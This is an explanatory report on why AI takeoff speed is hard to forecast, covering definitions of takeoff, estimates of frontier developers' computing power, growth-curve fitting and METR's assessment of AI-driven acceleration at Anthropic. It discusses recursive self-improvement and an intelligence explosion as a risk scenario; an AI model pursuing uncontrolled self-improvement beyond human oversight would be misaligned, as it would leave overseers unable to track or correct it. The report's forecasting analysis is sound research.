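# Why the speed of AI takeoff is hard to forecast: hidden computing power, self-copying models and uncertain rates of improvement

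## What is takeoff speed, and what must a forecaster know to estimate it?

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also outdo them at designing machines. Each machine would then build a better successor, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". This stayed theoretical for decades because machines did very little AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and expect these systems to automate most AI research and development (R&D) within a few years. Researchers disagree about how fast AI would improve after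 that.

Takeoff speed differs from a timeline, which forecasts when a given ability will arrive. Two people can both expect human-level AI in 2028 and still disagree about whether the next step takes three months or thirty years. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that much of today's disagreement about AI risk has this form, with many of the people who worry least expecting human-level AI soon but expecting AI to transform the world only much later. Some forecasters date the two milestones separately. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, has one date for the full automation of coding and another for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

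Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, found that if human-level AI is easier to build, it tends to arrive sooner and take off faster. Takeoff would require less progress, and it would begin while the largest projects still used a small share of the world's AI chips, so developers could raise that share quickly.

### Three measures of takeoff speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the period between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. He treated the rate of improvement as the effort put into making the system smarter, divided by the difficulty of doing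 so. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely of the three because effort would climb steeply once the AI itself supplied most of it.

Cotra calls the terms for both endpoints of this measure very slippery. It is hard to say how "super" an intelligence has to be without naming things it can do. She also notes that people with the very shortest timelines often have a milder kind of human-level AI in mind, so they start measuring earlier and their takeoff looks longer than it would under a stricter definition.

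Davidson instead measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough computing power to run an AI in place of every person doing those tasks. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, since one success such as self-driving vehicles might reach it, and 50% too high, since AI might already be transforming the world by then.

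Cotra's own measure of takeoff speed is how many years of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, would occur in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work in those fields. A year of progress here means the average yearly improvement people have made over the last 20 years or so. On the fast view, AI that improves its own software becomes vastly superhuman within months, then delivers centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback also requires automated physical production, so it builds gradually, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will only make research modestly faster or keep it from stagnating.

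These measures cover different stretches of time, so a number from one can't be used as if it came from another. Davidson's measure ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Cotra's would show very little change during an explosion confined to software, since physical technology would hardly have moved yet. Economic measures might lag further. Under Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, reproduced in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. The same review warns that acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before much of it reached the economy, so outsiders watching output would notice late.

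Takeoff speed is also separate from the shape of the path. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map arguments about AI risk, distinguishes speed from an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress until growth is nearly vertical, and from a discontinuity, which is a sudden jump off the earlier trend. It says the economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still expects an economy that doubles every few weeks or months.

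### Compute, training and copies

AI developers train, test and run their models on large fleets of specialised processors. Compute is the capacity of those processors to do this work, and analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip doing arithmetic at 8-bit precision.

A model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds to input. During training, the developer feeds the model text and other data, measures how far its outputs are from what they should be, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times on thousands of chips at once. The finished weights are stored in a file. Inference means loading that file onto chips and running the model to do work. Each running process is a copy, or instance, of the model. Any number of copies can run at the same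 time if there are enough chips, and each starts with everything the model learned in training. A company whose model can do an engineer's job could therefore add the equivalent of ten thousand engineers by getting more hardware, without having to find and teach new people.

Developers also spend a surprisingly large share of their compute on experiments, which are trial runs at various scales to find out which ideas deserve a full training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. This matters for takeoff because an AI doing research usually needs compute to test a new idea, which leaves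 less compute for running the AI itself.

Better methods can stand in for more chips. Algorithmic progress is improvement of this kind, reaching the same ability with less compute, and effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the methods used on it

In Davidson's illustration, one calculation in a training run using 2025 methods might do as much as ten using 2020 methods. If a developer triples its chips while its methods become twice as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold, but an outsider counting chips would see only the tripling.

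### The quantities a forecast needs

To estimate takeoff speed, a forecaster has to know how much compute there is, what share of it goes to AI research, how many copies of an AI model run on that share, how much the copies differ from one another, and how much each round of research improves the next. There is less evidence for each of these than for the one before it.

Outsiders can partly observe the stock of compute, so their estimates of it start from a measured quantity. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power behind its computing, about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines such disclosures with financial filings and analysts' figures to estimate OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because nobody outside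 Google knows exactly how it divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

Forecasters have estimates of the share of computing power that goes to research at a few companies, and they guess the share at the others. From reported figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2025 split was roughly half R&D and half inference for its products. Companies rarely publish this split, and past splits are a weak guide to future ones because management can change them. A developer that came to value research more than customers could move chips from serving customers to research without building anything.

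Forecasters have an estimate of how many copies could run, but not of how many are running. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's inference compute could sustain the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million human researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's models. This estimate spans a factor of a hundred. It also goes out of date faster than a count of chips, because capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

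Forecasters can only guess how much copies of a model will differ. The copies start out identical and come to differ through their instructions, their tools, the information they have seen and any further training. If they stay very similar, a million of them may keep producing the same ideas, and the millionth would add little. Chan and colleagues allow for researchers duplicating one another's work, but they model the automated workforce as a single quantity, with no separate term for variation among copies.

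The remaining quantity is the strength of the feedback, which researchers have estimated from the history of AI software. They measure it as returns to research, the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If research is fully automated and there is no other bottleneck, progress accelerates when this figure is above 1 and fades when it is below. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields, but the 90% intervals reach as low as 0.4 and as high as 3.2, and two of the three include values on both sides of 1. By contrast, the futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, puts the feedback at a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need to sustain itself. The estimates come from years when people did the research, so applying them to a takeoff seems to be guesswork.

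### Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

Under exponential growth a quantity increases by the same proportion in every equal period, so its doubling time is constant. If the doubling time is D, then n doublings take n × D. Under faster-than-exponential growth the proportional rate itself rises, and the doubling time shrinks. In the simplest case each doubling takes a fixed fraction q of the time the last one took, and n doublings take

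D × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

Chan and colleagues illustrate fully automated research with a first doubling of 4.5 months and a q of about 0.76, meaning each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Two doublings then take 7.9 months, compared with 9 months at a constant rate, a difference that could easily be missed in noisy data. Nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, take about 17 months, compared with more than 40 at a constant rate.

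Taken literally, the same formula fits infinitely many doublings into less than 19 months, which nobody believes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can outrun every exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, so this implausible result does not rule out fast takeoff, as some readers assume. Suppose successive doublings take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the total time still grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. Ord also gives a physical reason to expect growth to stay finite. Each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, because somebody or something has to design, train and deploy the next system. Unless that time falls towards zero quickly enough, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period. He therefore treats faster-than-exponential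 growth that stays finite as the default, though it could still be extremely fast.

The two kinds of growth are harder to tell apart in real data than in theory. The usual test case comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a professional engineer would need for software tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis with results up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, fitted several growth curves to METR's records. Two of the curves compare as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

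| | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to past results | about equal | about equal |
| Horizon reaches one month | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) |
| Horizon reaches 125 years | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The curves match for the past but differ by ten months at the nearer milestone and by more than two and a half years at the further one. Some forecasters tie the 125-year mark to the full automation of coding. The true uncertainty is larger than the brackets suggest, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exactly known.

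More data has helped only somewhat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability and found strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 on three of them. The best description across those three was a pair of straight lines, with the steeper one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. That would mean a single shift from one exponential to a faster one, without implying that another shift will follow. But several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

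The choice of scale can also change the shape of a progress curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined METR's 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A model moving through the 2-to-30-minute range would appear to improve rapidly on METR's chart after a fairly small gain in ability.

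## How much AI computing power exists, and how much can outsiders account for?

Outsiders estimate the world's stock of AI compute mainly from chip sales. The fullest public figures come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, which estimates how many chips the makers have sold, then which companies own them and which AI developers use them. The sales estimates start from company accounts, but some of the estimates of use start from much weaker evidence. For Meta, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) draws partly on analysts' off-hand remarks on a podcast.

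### Chips sold and chips running

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses these reports and analysts' estimates to work out how many chips of each type they have sold, then converts the total to H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases this conversion on each chip's peak speed. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work, because a fast chip with too little memory can spend much of its time waiting for data.

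By this method, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Fewer were in operation, since chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at about 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

Little evidence exists on how long AI chips take to go into use after they are sold. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The full lag can be longer, because a chip maker can record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, some time before the servers reach a data centre. Faults can add further delay, as in early 2025, when overheating racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 by months.

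Chips waiting for installation matter to a takeoff forecast because they can add computing power without further manufacturing. If chip makers had sold nothing after 2025, the computing power in operation would still have risen by between 25% and 67% as customers installed the chips they had already bought.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total. The 29% outside these five companies comes to nearly 6 million H100e, more than three times what OpenAI was using. Some of it belongs to SpaceX, Chinese companies and smaller cloud companies. But Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the world total under "Other", meaning buyers outside the large cloud companies, the frontier developers and China. Outsiders can't tell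 from the sales data whether those chips belong to, say, a bank or an unannounced AI project.

Data on who owns chips also doesn't show who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud companies, so the data lists their compute under owners such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google.

### The estimate for OpenAI

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total computing capacity over several years, measured as electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to H100e in two stages.

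The first stage works out how much power the computing equipment itself could draw. OpenAI apparently rounded its figure to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so it could be off by 50 megawatts either way. It's also unclear what the figure measures. It could be the peak draw of the computing equipment, or that of whole sites including cooling, which would be 1.1 to 1.7 times higher. Epoch AI gives 90% odds to the first reading, since the industry usually quotes power that way and the second would imply surprisingly little compute, just over 1 million H100e. It then allows for errors in OpenAI's own count, leaning slightly upwards. With the middle value for each adjustment:

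1,900 MW × 0.99 × 1.04 ≈ 1,950 MW

The 90% interval for this figure runs from 1,441 to 2,291 megawatts.

The second stage turns megawatts into chips. OpenAI mostly used Nvidia chips in 2025 and reportedly rents them on contracts lasting several years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each year's additions had about the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. The mix matters a lot. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, takes about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, takes about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of those gives about 1,210 H100e. A longer lag would mean fewer Blackwell chips in the fleet and a lower total. Across the whole fleet, including some older chips, the average works out at about 890 H100e per megawatt:

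1,950 MW × 890 H100e per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100e

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing power from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI divided its estimate of OpenAI's spending rate by the end of 2025 by the rental price of a chip and got 1.64 million H100e, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods start from different figures, so the close match is good evidence that the estimates are about right.

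The spending and power methods give estimates that differ more on growth. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000, so OpenAI's compute grew about 3.2-fold in 2025 by the first method and 4.5-fold by the second. Extending those rates for another two years would give totals that differ by a factor of about two.

### Other frontier developers

Epoch AI has less information about most of OpenAI's rivals. The fourth column of the table below shows the top of each 90% interval divided by the bottom, so a larger number means a less certain estimate.

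| Developer | Compute at end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom | Main starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 | Its own disclosure of power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
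| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 | Two well-documented data centres |

The rival in Anthropic's row is OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year, $6.8 billion, was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for each chip. The press figure for spending is fairly close to the one in Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share offering. According to Inc. Russia, the draft, which Reuters saw, gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025.

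Google DeepMind may have had as much compute as OpenAI. Most of the uncertainty is about its share of Google's chips. Epoch AI starts from the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owns and takes 69% of them as running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. This doesn't settle DeepMind's share. Part of the cloud half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, while part of the other half runs advertising and other products. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

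3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

DeepMind's combined share of Google's compute could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%, so even with an exact count of Google's chips, DeepMind's part would be uncertain by a factor of two. The official split is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, attributed about 40% of all Google's compute to training at DeepMind. If half goes to the cloud business, only about 10% is left for Gemini's consumer products, advertising and everything else.

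If Google gave DeepMind every chip it was running, DeepMind's computing power would roughly double, but Google would have to abandon its cloud customers and much of its advertising technology.

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running AI compute if chips take one quarter to install, and 51% if they take two, so about half or more was elsewhere. Epoch AI suggests that likely uses of the rest include work at smaller language-model companies, freely downloadable models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations, but it does not attempt a full breakdown.

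### Rented chips and models on other companies' clouds

Rented capacity can change hands quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 had been SpaceXAI's, and it alone equalled almost a quarter of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025. The companies made this deal public, but a private contract could move as much compute from one developer to another without any visible change at the site.

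Cloud companies also run frontier models for their own customers. The chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models might increase OpenAI's computing total by as much as 25%, but Epoch AI leaves them out, partly because OpenAI did not pay for them. Leaving them out is probably right for a takeoff forecast, since OpenAI may not be able to move those chips to research. Anthropic does pay for the compute that other cloud companies use to serve its models, so its total includes that compute, which made up roughly 10% of the total in 2025.

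The amount available for research is less certain than the total. If half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to R&D, that would be about 900,000 H100e. An earlier estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* put inference's share at a similar 44%. The accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, show $16.8 billion spent in 2025 on activities it describes as primarily shared AI research, though the figure also includes philanthropy and some legal costs. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind had around a million H100e for R&D.

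### Chinese, smuggled and state-held compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two separate estimates of China's compute. One added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled in, made in China or rented abroad. The other worked backwards from the compute that China's AI models would need for training and use. Both came to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100 chips. The match is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident of the number only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of remote access and smuggling.

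Remote access could be the larger of the two. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of about 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million. The upper bound is more than three times ChinaTalk's figure for all Chinese compute, including rented compute. Cloud companies' customer records might narrow the range, but the companies don't publish them.

Smuggling seems to distort estimates of who owns the chips more than estimates of the world total. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figures, but Nvidia sold those chips to somebody before they were smuggled, so they should already be among the 20 million, under the wrong owner. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports plans for data centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, that would need more than 115,000 chips restricted by US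 export controls. If Chinese companies obtained all of these chips, the chips would make up about 0.6% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which is too little to change a global estimate but about as much as some of China's largest known AI sites have.

State projects are harder to account for. Epoch AI's Chinese category covers companies based in China, whoever controls them, so it doesn't show how much computing power the government holds. Official targets don't help much either. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China's East Data West Computing programme aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaFLOPS in 2025, or 300 billion billion operations per second. Converting that target to H100e would require knowing which chips it covers, because it counts 32-bit operations and the ratio of 32-bit to 8-bit speed varies from chip to chip. The country's computing also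 includes supercomputers and hundreds of general data centres.

### What satellite images reveal

Large AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment has to sit outside, on the roof or around the walls. Analysts can count and measure the fans in satellite images to estimate how much power the building could use. The estimate can be off by up to a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn, according to Jacobs in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*.

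Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows one site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. By June 2025 the first building was complete and coloured streaks on its cooling fans indicated they were moving, so Epoch AI counted it as operational. In March 2026 a second building had its cooling towers, but no vapour was rising from them and a crane still stood over the roof. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third building was running by August, when Epoch AI estimated the whole site's capacity at 170 megawatts and its compute at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2.

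Other equipment at the site supports the power estimate. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the cooling on four buildings, one of them not yet running, pointed to 286 megawatts. The site's electrical substation could supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230.

The images can't show what is in the racks. Epoch AI assumes that the buildings are about 76% full, the reported figure for the surrounding district, and infers which chips they contain from Huawei's sales. It estimates that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Full racks would raise the estimate by about a third, but the choice of chip matters more. If the same 170 megawatts and rooftop fans served Nvidia's GB200s, the site would have about 205,000 H100e, two and a half times the estimate.

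Satellite images may not show who uses a site either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100e at another campus in Inner Mongolia and says only that the chips are "possibly" ByteDance's. Coverage is also limited. In November 2025, Epoch AI's map of thirteen of the largest American sites accounted for about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*. Epoch AI was 80% confident that the true power of the mapped sites was between 66% and 150% of its estimate. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to check compliance with future AI agreements. That seems about right, since much of the Horinger estimate comes from other sources.

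### Estimates of training compute

A developer's total compute sets only a loose upper limit on how much it uses to train a given model, and outsiders have estimated the training figure less accurately than the total. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Many took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report on the disclosure, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

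backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives an idea of the size of the error. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, replied there that he had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He had worked partly from assumptions about Anthropic's profit margins and how fully it used its chips. After the disclosure he halved his estimate of the hardware behind the original training, from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. He also pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

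For Anthropic's whole fleet, 10²⁶ operations is a small job. Its estimated 1.19 million H100e would finish in about three days at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, a fairly ordinary rate for training. Estimates of the fleet could therefore be accurate while estimates of a particular training run were wrong by a factor of three or more. Outsiders also can't see how developers divide a fleet between one large run and thousands of experiments.

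Training compute is also hard to define. The usual total adds pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, to the further training that follows. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy team point out that this total can leave out a lot of compute. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the small model's total omits the compute used to train the larger one. The total may also omit the compute used to generate artificial training text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 was about 25% of the compute used for pretraining. Kaplan's figure includes the later training, according to the LessWrong thread, but it could still omit some of this other compute.

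Even so, the disclosure changes how a forecaster should read recent progress. If models of a given ability took less compute than outsiders believed, better methods must have contributed more. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew this conclusion. He thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on methods, even if training runs hardly grow, although he still regards compute as an important basis for that research. An outsider watching only chips and power would have little warning of such a speed-up.

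### Growth in 2026

Most of these estimates describe the end of 2025, and the totals have grown a lot since. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would become about 52 million by the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That was double the previous quarter's shipments and more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

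Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, more than in all of 2025. Its spending is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute budget at $50 billion in testimony cited by Epoch AI. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus lists commitments of at least $518 billion over roughly ten years, about 80% of which the company must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

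Spending has become a less reliable guide to capacity, however. Google was due to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, Google is paying about $4.50 an hour for each H100e. Epoch AI had assumed $1.20 to $1.50 for Meta's long contracts in 2025. A forecaster who applied the 2025 price to Google's payments would conclude that it was getting three times as many chips as it really was. Capital spending is also an imprecise measure. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' total for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, but some of that pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance.

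Frontier developers can also grow by taking a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

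## How fast are models improving inside the companies that build them?

Effective compute depends on methods as well as chips. Outsiders usually learn about better methods when a company releases a model, which can be months after its researchers finished the work. In November 2026 outsiders got two earlier looks, when METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving and OpenAI published its records of how well its base models predict text. Both pointed to a sharp acceleration. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, whereas OpenAI attributed most of its own to long-term research and computing power.

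### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much AI had contributed, and whether anything was likely to stop it accelerating further. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, historical figures on the efficiency of its methods, counts of staff and code, internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews did not cover some topics. METR accepts no payment for this kind of work,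 according to AP, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. METR also considered other evidence. It thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

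Part of the case depends on unreleased models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. Anthropic finished training three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that, from released models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which analyzes that jump, raised the possibility that it began a faster trend. The unreleased models make a faster trend the more likely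 explanation, and outsiders learned their scores only through METR.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute could still have contributed to progress by growing at its old pace. METR's finding fits Kaplan's later disclosure that most of the year's Claude models took surprisingly little compute to train.

METR's estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty, and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Some arithmetic shows what this implies. Growth rose from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, growth without its help would have been about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6:

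1.9 ÷ (1.9 − 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.6

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report that the company had probably crossed it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes the threshold as AI doubling Anthropic's pace of progress. If the threshold counts only AI's contribution, METR's central estimates fall a little short of it, though their range of uncertainty easily includes a doubling.

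Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and has had some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

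METR's finding about bottlenecks is probably the most important one for takeoff speed, because bottlenecks affect whether a company doubles its pace once and stays there or keeps accelerating. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of those limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

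METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and METR said they did. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

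METR saw all the evidence and still could not settle the matter. It said that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. The 80% figure is a judgement that readers have little basis for trusting except METR's reputation, whereas the 1.9 figure comes from a defined index and has a stated interval.

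### What Anthropic and outsiders had expected

METR's team had not expected progress to accelerate substantially. Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and progress had depended on growing compute, so such a speed-up would probably have needed a remarkable increase in something else. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

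Public data in the spring gave mixed evidence of acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier developers other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean that either of the two main companies was speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to four-fold a year and Anthropic ten-fold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

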